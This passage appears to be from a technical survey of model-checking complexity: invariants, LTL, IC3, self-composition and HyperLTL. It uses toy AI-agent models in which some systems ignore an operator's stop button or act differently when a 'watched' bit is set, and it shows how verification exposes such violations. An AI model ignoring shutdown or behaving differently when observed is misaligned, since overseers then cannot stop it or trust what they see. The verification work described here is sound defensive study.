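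With k-induction, a SAT solver can often prove the invariant at a much smaller depth. The solver must show that no violation occurs within the first k steps, and that no sequence of k consecutive states with *link* true, reachable or not, leads to a state where *link* is false. In the maintenance example the second condition fails for every k, because the controller can stay in the unreachable state for any number of steps before the channel breaks. If the solver considers only sequences of distinct states, the proof succeeds at k = 2, because no transition connects two different states in which *link* is true. In a finite model, this version always determines eventually whether the invariant holds, but the k it needs can again be exponential.

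*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced IC3, an algorithm that builds an inductive invariant piece by piece. It maintains a sequence of conditions C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, where Cᵢ is true in every state that the system can reach within i steps and perhaps in some others. In the maintenance example, C₀ describes the initial state and C₁ starts out as *link*. A SAT solver looks for a state satisfying C₁ from which the channel can break, and finds the one with maintenance on. IC3 checks that no transition from C₀ leads there. It then searches for a simple condition that excludes this state and as many others as possible, and adds "maintenance is off" to C₁. Bradley found in experiments that this generalisation step can eliminate many states at once. In a model with 100 Boolean variables, a condition on one variable excludes half of all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Once two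 neighbouring conditions coincide, no transition leads out of them, and they form an inductive invariant. Each SAT query covers only one transition and so stays small, though there may be exponentially many queries.

### Checking a property of single traces

S2 requires that every press of stop eventually leads to a halt. This is a liveness property, so the model checker has to look for an infinite path that violates it. In a finite model, any infinite path must revisit some state, so the checker only needs to consider paths that enter a loop and repeat it forever. The standard method turns the problem into a search for a loop in a somewhat larger graph. Vardi describes it in detail in *Alternating Automata and Program Verification*.

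It begins by negating the requirement. S2 is G (stop → F halt), so a trace violates it exactly if it satisfies F (stop ∧ G ¬halt), which means that at some point the operator presses stop and the agent never halts from then on. A Büchi automaton with two states accepts exactly these traces. In the state *waiting*, it can read any label and stay there. If the label contains *stop* but not *halt*, it can also move to the state *ignored*, where it can read only labels without *halt*. Because *ignored* is accepting, the automaton accepts a trace if it can enter *ignored* at some press of stop and remain there forever.

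Next, the model checker combines the automaton with the model. Each node of the product is a pair, made of a model state and an automaton state, and both parts move together, with the automaton reading the label of the current model state. For system B, whose agent may ignore the button, the product has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs:

| Pair | Next pairs |
|---|---|
| running, *waiting* | (running, *waiting*), (pressed, *waiting*) |
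| pressed, *waiting* | (running, *waiting*), (halted, *waiting*), (running, *ignored*), (halted, *ignored*) |
| halted, *waiting* | (halted, *waiting*) |
| running, *ignored* | (running, *ignored*), (pressed, *ignored*) |
| pressed, *ignored* | (running, *ignored*), (halted, *ignored*) |
| halted, *ignored* | none |

The remaining task is to find a loop reachable from the start that contains an accepting pair. The pair (running, *ignored*) leads to itself, and the path (running, *waiting*), (pressed, *waiting*), (running, *ignored*) reaches it. Dropping the automaton states gives the counterexample *running, pressed, running, running, …*, in which the operator presses stop once and the agent keeps running forever. In system A, *pressed* leads only to *halted*, so the search reaches the accepting pair (halted, *ignored*), which has no successor. The search finds no accepting loop, so S2 holds.

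We can find such a loop in time linear in the size of the product, for example by grouping the pairs that can reach each other. For a model with a million states, the product with this automaton has at most two million pairs, so checking S2 takes roughly twice as long as checking S1.

Longer formulas can need much larger automata. In Vardi's construction, each state of the final automaton corresponds to a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. The sets change from step to step according to simple rules. For instance, φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. A formula of length f has at most about f subformulas, and therefore 2^O(f) such sets. The product then has |model| × 2^O(f) pairs, and because the search is linear, this gives the textbook bound mentioned earlier,

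|model| × 2^O(|formula|).

Vardi credits this bound to Lichtenstein and Pnueli, Sistla and Clarke, and Vardi and Wolper, who published it in the mid-1980s. The bound depends on negating the formula before building the automaton. Building a Büchi automaton for the original formula and then complementing it adds another exponential increase in size. Leaving constants aside, a formula of length 10 would then give 2¹⁰²⁴ states instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

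Some natural requirements need an automaton whose size is exponential in the length of the requirement. Suppose a system has n stop channels and at least one of them must never fail, written G link₁ ∨ … ∨ G linkₙ. A trace violates this if every channel fails at some time, perhaps at different times. An automaton for the violating traces has to keep track of which channels have failed so far, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. With 20 channels, that makes about a million states.

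### Where the hardness of LTL comes from

Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete when the formula is part of the input. The upper bound holds because a machine can guess a violating path through the product and compute each automaton state only when it gets there, so it never has to store the whole automaton. According to Vardi, the memory needed is proportional to (|formula| + log |model|)².

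The lower bound holds because a short formula can force a trace to run through exponentially many combinations before it repeats. Demri and Schnoebelen show this by translating quantified Boolean formulas, such as ∀x ∃y (x ↔ y). Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Their model has one fork for each variable, with branches for "true" and "false". After the last fork, the path passes a checkpoint for each clause of the Boolean formula, where it must pick a literal (a variable or its negation) that makes the clause true. It can then return to any fork and choose again.

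The LTL formula also requires that every literal picked agree with the current values of the variables, and that the path take both branches for each "for all" variable before it changes any earlier variable. In the example, the path sets x and y to true, passes the checkpoints, returns to the first fork, sets both to false and passes the checkpoints again. If the Boolean formula has n "for all" variables, the path has to go through at least 2ⁿ combinations of values, while the model and the LTL formula grow only polynomially. Some trace of the model satisfies the LTL formula exactly when the quantified formula is true.

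Demri and Schnoebelen worked out how much of LTL it takes to get this effect, covering a wide range of fragments. The table gives the complexity of finding a violating trace in an explicit model. "Nesting" is the number of temporal operators inside one another, so S2 has nesting two.

| Formulas | Cost |
|---|---|
| only F and G | NP-complete |
| only X | NP-complete |
| F, G and X | PSPACE-complete |
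| F, G and X, with bounded nesting | NP-complete |
| U, with nesting at most two | PSPACE-complete |
| U, with only two atomic statements | PSPACE-complete |
| U, with only one atomic statement | polynomial time |
| any operators, with both nesting and number of atomic statements bounded | NL-complete |

LTL model checkers work well in practice despite the PSPACE result, and a common explanation is that engineers write formulas with little nesting, usually two levels, or three with fairness assumptions. The table only partly supports this. Once formulas contain U, limiting either the nesting or the vocabulary alone isn't enough to bring the cost down to that of an invariant, but limiting both is. Even then the constants are discouragingly large, because the proof relies on there being only finitely many essentially different formulas within the two limits, and the bound on their number gains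 two exponentials with each level of nesting. A simpler and probably better explanation is that formulas like S2 have tiny automata.

### How large is the gap?

An invariant is NL-complete and LTL is PSPACE-complete, which sounds like an enormous difference. But the PSPACE result for LTL counts the formula as part of the input. The gap disappears when one holds the formula fixed, and it also disappears when the model is compact:

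| | Explicit model, fixed requirement | Explicit model, requirement part of the input | Compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants, such as S1 | NL-complete | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formulas, such as S2 | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

If the formula is fixed, so is the size of the automaton. A nondeterministic machine can then look for a path to an accepting pair and a path from that pair back to itself, which takes two graph reachability searches. Checking an LTL formula therefore has the same system complexity as checking an invariant.

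*Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) showed that LTL can still be checked in polynomial memory when the model is given by any reasonable kind of compact description. The same holds for the basic branching-time logic. The proof bounds the length of the violating path. If any path violates the formula, one such path enters a loop after at most N × 2^f steps, where N is the number of states and f the length of the formula, and the loop has at most f × N × 2^f steps. For 100 Boolean variables and a formula of length 20, the path enters its loop within 2¹²⁰ steps. A path that long could not be stored, but counting its steps takes only about 120 bits. The algorithm guesses the path one state at a time and stores the current state, the current set of subformulas and a few items about the loop.

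A model with n variables has up to 2ⁿ states, and multiplying by 2^f gives 2ⁿ⁺ᶠ. In the worst case, a formula of length f therefore adds about as much work as f more state variables, up to a constant factor, and the automaton for S2 adds as much as one. When a world model has many thousands of variables, even a long LTL specification need not account for most of the work. Demri and colleagues measured difficulty more finely, by the number of components and the length of the formula, and also found that checking LTL on a combination of components is exactly as hard as checking reachability.

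### Turning trace properties into invariants

The same tools may not work equally well for invariants and trace properties, even when the two problems have equal complexity. Many of the most efficient techniques apply only to reachability, and searching for loops with decision diagrams requires nested iterations. Engineers therefore often translate a trace property into an invariant of a larger model. The overhead of this translation is easiest to measure in added state bits.

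A safety property can be checked by adding a monitor, a small component that reads the labels and raises an alarm once a violation is certain. The property holds if the system never reaches a state with the alarm on. For example, suppose the agent must have halted one step after any press of stop, G (stop → X halt). One extra bit records whether the operator pressed stop in the previous step, and the alarm turns on when this bit is true and *halt* is false. If the agent has 1,000 steps to halt, the monitor needs a ten-bit counter instead.

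For an arbitrary safety formula in LTL, the obvious monitor detects every bad beginning, meaning every finite beginning of a trace that already guarantees a violation. *On the construction of fine automata for safety properties* explains that an automaton that does this may need doubly exponentially many states, and hence exponentially many bits. But a model checker needs to detect only one bad beginning on each violating trace. In *Model checking of safety properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) showed how to avoid the second exponential by reusing the ordinary automaton for the negated formula and searching for bad beginnings instead of bad loops. That automaton has exponentially many states, so the number of extra bits is only proportional to the length of the formula. For a formula of length 10, again ignoring constants, that means ten extra bits instead of about a thousand.

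Liveness properties such as S2 need another method, since no finite beginning of a trace violates them. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, use the fact that every violation in a finite model contains a loop. They add a second copy of the state variables. The enlarged model saves its current state in the copy at any moment the model checker chooses. If a later state equals the saved one, the path has closed a loop, and an extra flag records whether the desired event has occurred. The liveness property holds in the original model exactly if the enlarged model never closes a loop without that event having occurred.

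For S2, the construction needs one bit, set by a press and cleared by a halt, to track whether a press is still unanswered. The model may save a state only while this bit is on, and a halt also cancels the saved state. S2 then becomes the invariant that the current state never equals a state saved at an earlier step. In system B, the model can save *running* just after the operator presses stop, and one step later it is in *running* again. This violates the invariant, and the path is the same counterexample that the automata method found. The invariant holds in system A because a halt always cancels the saved state before that state can repeat.

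The copy adds n bits, and two more record whether it is in use and whether a press is unanswered, so a model with n state bits grows to 2n + 2. With 20 bits, the number of possible combinations rises from about a million to about 4.4 trillion. Biere and colleagues show that the number of reachable states can also grow quadratically, which adds to the work of an explicit search. In their basic version, each fairness assumption, for example that some component gets its turn infinitely often, adds another bit.

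The earlier step counter, which limits the wait to the number of states N, also adds about n bits, but the search may have to continue until the counter passes N. With a saved state, the search can stop much earlier. Biere and colleagues prove that every state their construction can reach lies within r + 3d + 3 steps of the start, where r is the greatest distance from the start to any reachable state and d is the greatest distance between any two connected states. With a million states and r = d = 50, the search needs at most 203 rounds, compared with about a million for the counter.

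They tried the construction on a protocol in which devices on a FireWire bus elect a leader. With four devices of two ports each, a conventional liveness check with decision diagrams took 129 rounds and 357 seconds. The translated version took 36 rounds but 1,376 seconds, because each round worked on larger diagrams. On a version with a deliberate error, the translated check was again slower overall, but it always gives a counterexample of minimal length. The translation was still useful because it let any tool for invariants check liveness, including later ones such as IC3.

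More recent algorithms split the work into many smaller safety checks. *Understanding IC3* (Bradley) describes FAIR, which extends the ideas of IC3 to all properties that Büchi automata can express, and therefore to all of LTL. *Avoiding the Shoals* (Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) presents rlive, which also runs a sequence of safety checks. Whenever rlive refutes a possible counterexample to the liveness property, it uses the result to constrain the model, which narrows the search for the next one.

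## What does it cost to compare traces when all the trace quantifiers are of one kind?

S3 requires the agent to act at the same steps on any two traces with the same task inputs and the same presses of stop. No property of single traces is equivalent to S3, so the methods for LTL don't apply to it directly, but they can be used after self-composition, which runs two copies of the model side by side and treats the pair as one larger model.

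A state of the pair is (s, s′), where s is the state of the first copy and s′ that of the second. The pair starts in (s₀, s₀), and at each step both copies make a transition, chosen independently. Any two traces of the original model, placed next to each other, form one trace of the pair, and every trace of the pair arises in this way. If we number the atomic statements by copy, S3 holds in the model exactly when this LTL formula holds in the pair:

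G ((task₁ ↔ task₂) ∧ (stop₁ ↔ stop₂)) → G (act₁ ↔ act₂)

For example, suppose system D begins in *start*, labelled {link, task}. It then moves either to *seen*, labelled {link, task, watched}, or to *unseen*, labelled {link, task, act}, and stays there. Pairing D with itself gives nine states, five of them reachable: (start, start) and the four combinations of *seen* and *unseen*. In (seen, unseen) the inputs agree but the actions differ, and the pair never leaves that state. The path (start, start), (seen, unseen), (seen, unseen), … is therefore a counterexample to S3, and an engineer can read the two runs from it.

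### From a million states to a trillion pairs

Self-composition squares the number of states. A model with a million states and ten transitions from each becomes one with 10¹² states and a hundred transitions from each. Searching it takes about 10¹⁴ steps instead of 10⁷. At ten million steps per second, the search takes nearly four months instead of one second.

The search is often much smaller, because the model checker can discard a pair as soon as the inputs of the two copies differ. Suppose *task* and *stop* fully determine the agent's state, apart from the *watched* bit. Then, as long as their inputs agree, the two copies can differ only in that bit, so the search visits at most two million pairs.

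Adding a second copy of a compact model only doubles its length, since the copy needs its own set of variables. A model with 20 Boolean variables becomes one with 40, which can take about 10¹² combinations of values. The short description therefore helps only tools that don't list states one by one, such as IC3.

We can also turn S3 into an invariant of the pair. As written, two runs whose actions differ at some step violate S3 only if their inputs agree forever, so the model checker has to look for a loop. But if both copies can always continue with the same inputs, S3 is equivalent to requiring that the actions agree for as long as the inputs have agreed. One extra bit records whether the inputs have agreed so far, and the invariant is that the actions agree whenever this bit is on.

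### Where the method comes from

*Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) developed the method to verify noninterference, a computer security requirement that a program's public outputs not depend on its secret inputs. Clarkson and colleagues give a small program that violates such a requirement: if the secret h is 0, it sets the public variable l to 1, and otherwise it sets l to 0. To expose the leak, one runs the program followed by a copy with renamed variables h′ and l′, and uses an ordinary verifier to check whether l = l′ at the end. The check fails because h = 0 and h′ = 1 give l = 1 and l′ = 0. The journal version by Barthe and colleagues emphasises that the composed program only has to satisfy a safety property, so existing program logics and model checkers can verify it.

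In 2005 Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken extended the method to every property that two finite traces can refute, and called these 2-safety properties. More generally, a k-safety property is one where every violation shows up in at most k finite beginnings of traces, and neither continuing those traces nor adding others can repair it. Ordinary safety is 1-safety. S3 as originally written is not quite a 2-safety property, because the inputs of the two runs might still diverge later, but the version with the extra bit is.

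Some requirements can only be checked by comparing more than two traces. Suppose a system splits a secret into five shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and outputs one share per run. The requirement that the system never reveal all five shares across its runs is a 5-safety property, and a model checker can verify it as a safety property of five copies of the system.

The order in which the copies run affects how hard the proof is. Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers. If the first copy finishes before the second starts, the proof needs an invariant that describes exactly what sum the first copy computed. If the copies take turns, one addition each, the invariant only needs to state that their running totals are equal after each round. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes aligning the copies like this as an established technique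 for making the invariants easier.

### Why the complexity class stays the same

A HyperLTL formula is alternation-free if its quantifiers are all "for all" or all "there is". Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez proved in *Algorithms for Model Checking HyperLTL and HyperCTL∗* that model checking these formulas is NL-complete in the size of the model and PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner state in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) that the combined complexity is also PSPACE-complete. These are the same complexity classes as for LTL.

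The NL result holds because a guessing machine needs to store only one state per copy, so k copies take about k times the memory of one. When the formula is fixed, k is a constant, and the memory stays proportional to the logarithm of the model's size. For the combined complexity, a formula of length f has at most f quantifiers, so the machine stores at most f states and the current set of subformulas, which takes polynomial memory. Both lower bounds carry over from LTL, the case with a single "for all".

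Combining k copies of a compact model with n variables gives a compact model with kn variables. Model checking on compact models is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and alternation-free HyperLTL.

An explicit search over k copies of a system with N states may still have to visit Nᵏ combinations of states. For a million states, that is 10¹² with two copies and 10¹⁸ with three. The number is polynomial in N for any fixed k, so the complexity class does not reflect how quickly the search becomes impractical as k grows.

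Formulas with only "there is" quantifiers need the same search. An engineer might ask whether there are two traces with the same task inputs such that the agent halts on one and never halts on the other. The model checker looks for a path through the two copies that shows this, as it does for a violation of S3, but here finding a path means the formula is true. If a formula mixes the two kinds of quantifier, as S4 does, no single path through the copies can prove it true or false.

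### What MCHyper could check

The first prototype model checker for HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues built in 2014, verified models with up to ten states. MCHyper, the tool that Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez built for alternation-free formulas, works on circuits instead. A circuit holds its state in latches, which store one bit each. For a circuit with n latches and a formula with k quantifiers, MCHyper builds a new circuit whose size is at most kn plus the length of the formula. It then passes this circuit to ABC, an existing hardware model checker, which can check it using IC3, bounded model checking or interpolation.

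The table shows some of their results, with the time of the fastest of the three methods.

| Circuit | Latches | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2C bus controller | 254 | The address input does not affect the bus | violated | 0.07 s |
| I2C bus controller | 254 | With writing disabled, the controller's inputs do not affect the bus | holds | 1.38 s |
| Ethernet core | 21,093 | The data input does not affect the output | violated | 6.27 s |
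| Bakery protocol, 7 processes | 136 | The protocol treats two processes symmetrically | holds | 313 s |
| Hamming encoder | 27 | Any two code words differ in at least 3 bits | holds | 1.25 s |

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *AutoHyper*, say that MCHyper can check circuits with thousands of latches. In these case studies, however, only the Ethernet core was that large, and MCHyper found a counterexample for it. A counterexample needs only one pair of runs, whereas a proof has to cover every pair. The largest circuit for which MCHyper found a proof had 254 latches. Even that circuit is far too large for explicit search, since two copies have 508 latches and about 10¹⁵³ combinations of values.

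Stating a comparison correctly can take a lot of work, as it did for the Bakery protocol. In this protocol, processes draw numbered tickets for access to a shared resource, and the lowest number goes first. Finkbeiner and colleagues required that swapping the turns of processes 0 and 1 swap their behaviour. MCHyper first found that process 0 ran whenever the scheduler selected a nonexistent process. After they excluded such runs, it found that the protocol treated the two processes differently when both competed for the resource.

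They then made the tie-breaking rule an input and swapped it too, but the order in which the protocol compared process numbers still caused unequal delays. The requirement held only after they changed the protocol to make this comparison in one step. Rewriting the formula so that outputs need to match only while the inputs have matched, as with S3 above, significantly reduced verification times and made the proof for seven processes possible.

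### When the number of traces grows with the requirement

Some systems have to reveal a little about a secret, as a password checker does when it reveals whether a guess was right. A quantitative hyperproperty limits how many traces may stand in a certain relation, and so can limit how much a system leaks. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, consider deterministic programs whose secret is equally likely to have any of its possible values. Such a program leaks at most c bits if, for each observable input, it has at most 2ᶜ different observable outputs. In HyperLTL, this condition is that among any 2ᶜ + 1 traces with the same observable inputs, at least two have the same observable outputs.

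With c = 0, the formula compares two traces and allows no leak, as in S3. With c = 4, it compares 17 traces, so a model with 20 variables grows to 340 variables, which allow about 10¹⁰² combinations of values. With c = 10, it compares 1,025 traces, and the same model grows to 20,500 variables.

This is consistent with the PSPACE result, which measures memory against the length of the formula. The formula for "at most ten bits" has 1,025 quantifiers and compares the outputs of more than half a million pairs of traces. Its length grows exponentially with c, so memory polynomial in that length is exponential in c, and the running time of an explicit search can be doubly exponential in c.

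Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah avoid the extra copies by counting. Their algorithm uses one copy of the model for a reference trace and one for the traces compared with it, and counts how many different outputs go with the same observable input. It first checks whether the count is infinite, which happens if the second copy can go round a loop any number of times before moving on to another loop, and each number of repetitions gives a different output for the same input. If the count is finite, the algorithm computes it by working backwards from the accepting loops. The memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the limit, since a counter up to 1,024 takes about ten bits. But it may need memory polynomial in the size of the model, while self-composition needs only logarithmic memory for a fixed formula.

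An experiment compared an implementation of this idea with MCHyper on an eight-bit passcode checker that has only nine latches. Both tools had an hour for each limit.

| Leakage limit | Quantifiers in MCHyper's formula | MCHyper | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1.3 s | 2 s |
| 4 bits | 16 | 97 s | 4 s |
| 5 bits | 32 | timeout | 8 s |
| 6 bits | 64 | timeout | 335 s |
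| 8 bits | 256 | timeout | timeout |

At the five-bit limit, MCHyper's circuit has 288 latches, nine in each of 32 copies. The two copies of the I2C controller have more latches, 508, but ABC found a proof for them in 1.38 seconds. The number of latches is therefore a poor guide to the running time when the formula relates many copies to each other.

### Two copies of a neural network

Self-composition also applies to neural networks. A feed-forward network has no loops, so comparing its outputs requires no temporal operators. A fairness requirement might be that two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, always receive the same decision. Global robustness requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs produce similar outputs. To verify either property, one takes two copies of the network with the same weights, lets both inputs vary, and uses a verifier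 to check whether any permitted pair of inputs produces a forbidden pair of outputs. Local robustness needs only one copy, because it compares variations of one given input with that input, whose output is a known constant.

Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. A network with 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of on and off, and two copies together have up to about 10³⁰. Such questions are NP-hard even for a single copy, but as with S3, the similarity between the copies can remove much of the work that the second copy adds.

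For example, suppose a unit that outputs max(0, z) receives z in one copy and z′ in the other, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it can conclude only that they differ by at most 1. If it tracks the difference instead, it finds that the outputs differ by at most 0.1, because max(0, z) changes by no more than z does.

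A rule that similar inputs must always receive the same class is too strict. Any classifier that assigns different classes to different parts of a connected range of inputs would violate it, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together. One remedy is to apply the rule only where the network gives its chosen class a high enough score, so that inputs near the boundary don't count as violations.

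## Why does alternating “for all” and “there exists” make the cost nonelementary?

S4 requires that for every trace there is one with the same task inputs on which the operator presses stop and the agent later halts:

∀π. ∃π′. G (task_π ↔ task_π′) ∧ F (stop_π′ ∧ F halt_π′)

Self-composition cannot settle whether S4 holds, because refuting it requires a trace π for which every possible π′ fails. The general algorithm for HyperLTL therefore eliminates the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost, until only an ordinary search for a loop remains. Clarkson and colleagues proved in 2014 that HyperLTL model checking is decidable, and Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez published the algorithm in terms of automata in 2015.

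### The algorithm on a small system

Suppose system E starts in *busy* and has these states:

| State | Label | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| *busy* | {link, task} | *busy*, *pressed*, *idle* |
| *pressed* | {link, task, stop} | *stopped* |
| *stopped* | {link, task, halt} | *stopped* |
| *idle* | {link} | *idle* |

The algorithm first builds a Büchi automaton for the body of S4, the part after the quantifiers. The automaton reads two traces at once, so each letter is a pair of labels, one from π and one from π′. It needs three states: *before* (no press on π′ yet), *after* (a press but no halt yet) and *done*, which is accepting. In every state, it can read only pairs whose labels agree on *task*.

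Next, the algorithm combines this automaton with the model, so that π′ has to be a trace that E can really produce. Of the 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, five are reachable:

| Combination | Label required on π | Next combinations |
|---|---|---|
| busy, *before* | with *task* | (busy, *before*), (pressed, *before*), (idle, *before*) |
| pressed, *before* | with *task* | (stopped, *after*) |
| stopped, *after* | with *task* | (stopped, *done*) |
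| stopped, *done* | with *task* | (stopped, *done*) |
| idle, *before* | without *task* | (idle, *before*) |

The third step, called projection, eliminates "there is a π′". It deletes the labels of π′ from the transitions, leaving only the conditions on π in the middle column. The resulting automaton reads π alone and guesses a suitable π′ as it goes. Its only accepting combination is (stopped, *done*), so it accepts exactly the traces on which *task* is true at every step, which are the traces that have the partner S4 requires.

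The fourth step, complementation, builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces the previous automaton rejects. In this example, those are the traces on which *task* is false at some step, and two states are enough to recognise them.

Finally, the algorithm combines the complement with the model again, this time for π, and searches for an accepting loop as in LTL model checking. It finds the path *busy, idle, idle, …*. On this trace the task input stops after the first step, and no trace with those task inputs contains a press, so S4 fails. If we remove *idle* from E, the search finds no loop and S4 holds.

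Finkbeiner describes the algorithm in a slightly different order. This version first negates the whole formula, which turns S4 into "there is a π such that for all π′ the body fails". It then handles each "for all" by complementing, projecting and complementing again, because "for all" means the same as "there is no exception". For S4, the first complementation only undoes the negation of the body. Clarkson and colleagues noticed that building the automaton for the original body directly avoids this step.

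Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind need no complementation between them, but each switch between the two kinds requires one. Generalised noninterference, a security policy of the form ∀∀∃, has one switch and therefore requires one complementation, like S4.

### Why complementation is expensive

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs succeeds. Its complement accepts a trace only if every one of those runs fails, so it must keep track of all the runs at once. For finite sequences, it can do this by storing the set of states the original automaton might be in, and an automaton with n states has 2ⁿ such sets.

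For infinite traces, the complement automaton has to store something like a ranking of the states as well as the set of states. A run of a Büchi automaton fails if it visits accepting states only finitely often, and the set alone doesn't record which runs keep visiting them. In 1988 Shmuel Safra gave a construction with 2^O(n log n) states for an automaton with n states, and Max Michel showed in the same year that this growth is unavoidable.

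Michel's example uses sequences of the numbers 1 to n and a separator #. A sequence is circular if some of its numbers form a cycle in which each is directly followed by the next infinitely often. The repeating sequence 1 2 3 # 1 2 3 # … is not circular, because its only pairs of neighbouring numbers, 1 2 and 2 3, do not form a cycle. A sequence in which both 1 2 and 2 1 keep appearing is circular. An automaton with n + 1 states can recognise circular sequences by guessing the cycle one number at a time.

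The complement must accept the repeating sequence for each of the n! orderings of the numbers. If it visited the same state infinitely often on two of them, say 1 2 3 # … and 2 1 3 # …, it could switch back and forth between the two sequences at that state and would accept the mixture too. But the mixture contains both 1 2 and 2 1 infinitely often, so it is circular and the complement must reject it. The same contradiction arises for any two orderings, because they put some pair of numbers in opposite order. Each ordering therefore needs at least one state of its own, so the complement has at least n! states. For n = 10, an automaton with 11 states has a complement with at least 3,628,800 states.

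Complementing a deterministic automaton, which has only one run on each trace, at most doubles the number of states. Projection makes complementation harder because it can give the automaton several runs on the same trace. In the example, the automaton for the body of S4 is deterministic, but after projection the combination (busy, *before*) has three possible successors for the same label on π. When quantifiers alternate, the algorithm has to complement an automaton it has just projected.

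### Automaton sizes through two alternations

A stricter version of S4 has two alternations. System B, whose agent may ignore the button, satisfies S4 because the agent sometimes obeys. To rule this out, one can require that for every trace there be some pattern of presses, with the same task inputs, after which the agent halts whatever else happens:

∀π. ∃π′. ∀π″. G (task_π ↔ task_π′) ∧ F stop_π′ ∧ (G ((task_π′ ↔ task_π″) ∧ (stop_π′ ↔ stop_π″)) → F (stop_π″ ∧ F halt_π″))

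System A satisfies this formula, but System B violates it because, for any pattern of presses, it has a trace on which the agent ignores them all.

Let N be the number of states in the model, and b the number of states in the automaton for the body or its negation. For a body of length f, b is at most 2^O(f). The table shows the worst case, and its last column uses b = 3 and N = 10 and assumes that complementing an automaton with n states produces one with n! states.

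| After this step | States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| automaton for the body | b | 3 |
| model and projection, innermost quantifier | b × N | 30 |
| first complementation | 2^O(bN log bN) | 30!, about 2.7 × 10³² |
| model and projection, next quantifier | N times as many | about 2.7 × 10³³ |
| second complementation | exponential in the previous row | a number with about 10³⁵ digits |

For S4, the algorithm stops at the fourth row and searches for an accepting loop. For the stricter version, it has to continue to the fifth row and combine that automaton with the model once more. A third alternation would add another exponential.

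As with LTL, a machine that can guess never has to store these automata. It remembers only a few states at a time, and the number of bits needed for each is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. In the example, a state in the fourth row takes about 111 bits. If the model has a million states, a state in that row takes about 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, whereas the search for a violation of S3 needs only about 40 bits for the current pair of states. An ordinary computer has far more than 7.5 megabytes of memory, but a search that uses that much can take so many steps that the number of steps has millions of digits.

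This saving is why the memory needed has one fewer exponential than the size of the automaton. For a fixed formula with one alternation, the memory grows only slightly faster than N, so the problem is in PSPACE. With two alternations, the memory grows exponentially with N. It has one more exponential in the length of the formula than in N, because b can itself be exponential in f.

### Why no cleverer algorithm removes the tower

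So far the tower of exponentials belongs to one particular algorithm. Clarkson and colleagues proved that every other algorithm has it too, by translating an older problem into HyperLTL model checking. The older problem concerns QPTL, which adds quantifiers over atomic statements to LTL. In QPTL, ∃a. ψ means that ψ holds for some way of making a true or false at each step. For example, the formula

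∀a. ∃b. G (b ↔ X a)

is true, because whatever values a takes over time, b can always take the value that a will have one step later.

The translation uses a model with only two states. The statement p is true in one and false in the other, and each state can lead to either. After the first step, the traces of this model are all possible infinite sequences of true and false, so choosing a trace is the same as choosing values for an atomic statement. The example becomes

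∀π. ∃π′. X G (p_π′ ↔ X p_π)

where the first X skips the initial state, which is the same for all traces. The model satisfies the HyperLTL formula exactly when the QPTL formula is true. The number of alternations stays the same and the formula hardly grows.

Sistla, Vardi and Wolper showed in the 1980s that deciding QPTL formulas with k alternations is complete for k-EXPSPACE. With one alternation, a formula of length polynomial in n can describe a computer whose tape has 2ⁿ squares. The "there exists" quantifiers introduce traces that together record a whole computation as successive snapshots of the tape, with each square's n-bit address next to it.

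The formula must then ensure that each snapshot follows from the one before. This means comparing every square with the square at the same address in the next snapshot, about 2ⁿ steps later, which LTL alone has no short way to do. A "for all" quantifier solves this by ranging over all ways of placing marks on the sequence. Whenever the marks pick out two squares with the same address in consecutive snapshots, the formula requires the contents of the second to follow from the first and its neighbours by the computer's rules. Expressing "the same address" takes only one short clause for each of the n bits.

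With another alternation, the addresses can have 2ⁿ bits, because an additional quantifier can find the matching bits of two long addresses. The tape then has 2^(2ⁿ) squares, while the formula is only slightly longer. Each further alternation adds one more level to this tower of exponents.

If an algorithm could check all formulas with k alternations using much less memory than this, every problem in k-EXPSPACE could be solved in less memory too. That would contradict the theorem that strictly more problems can be solved with exponentially more memory, so the lower bound applies to any method, with or without automata. However, the formulas in the proof encode a machine's computations, and a short requirement on an AI agent may be very different from them.

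S4 is PSPACE-hard even when the formula is fixed and only the model varies. Suppose the model's first step leads into one of two parts. In the first part, nobody ever presses stop, and every sequence of task inputs is possible. In the second, the operator always presses stop and the agent halts, but a complicated set of transitions determines which sequences of task inputs are possible. S4 holds exactly when the second part can produce every sequence. Deciding whether a nondeterministic machine can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Clarkson and colleagues obtained PSPACE-hardness for HyperLTL from SecLTL, another logic for secrecy requirements.

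### The costs side by side

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner collected the results for HyperLTL on general models. Clarkson and colleagues contributed the costs in the combined size of model and formula for formulas with one or more alternations. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez contributed the same costs for formulas without alternation. The general result in the size of the model comes from Rabe's 2016 work. The table also includes invariants and LTL, and all its models are explicit.

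| Requirement | Example | In the size of the model | In the size of model and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| State invariant | S1 | NL-complete | NL-complete |
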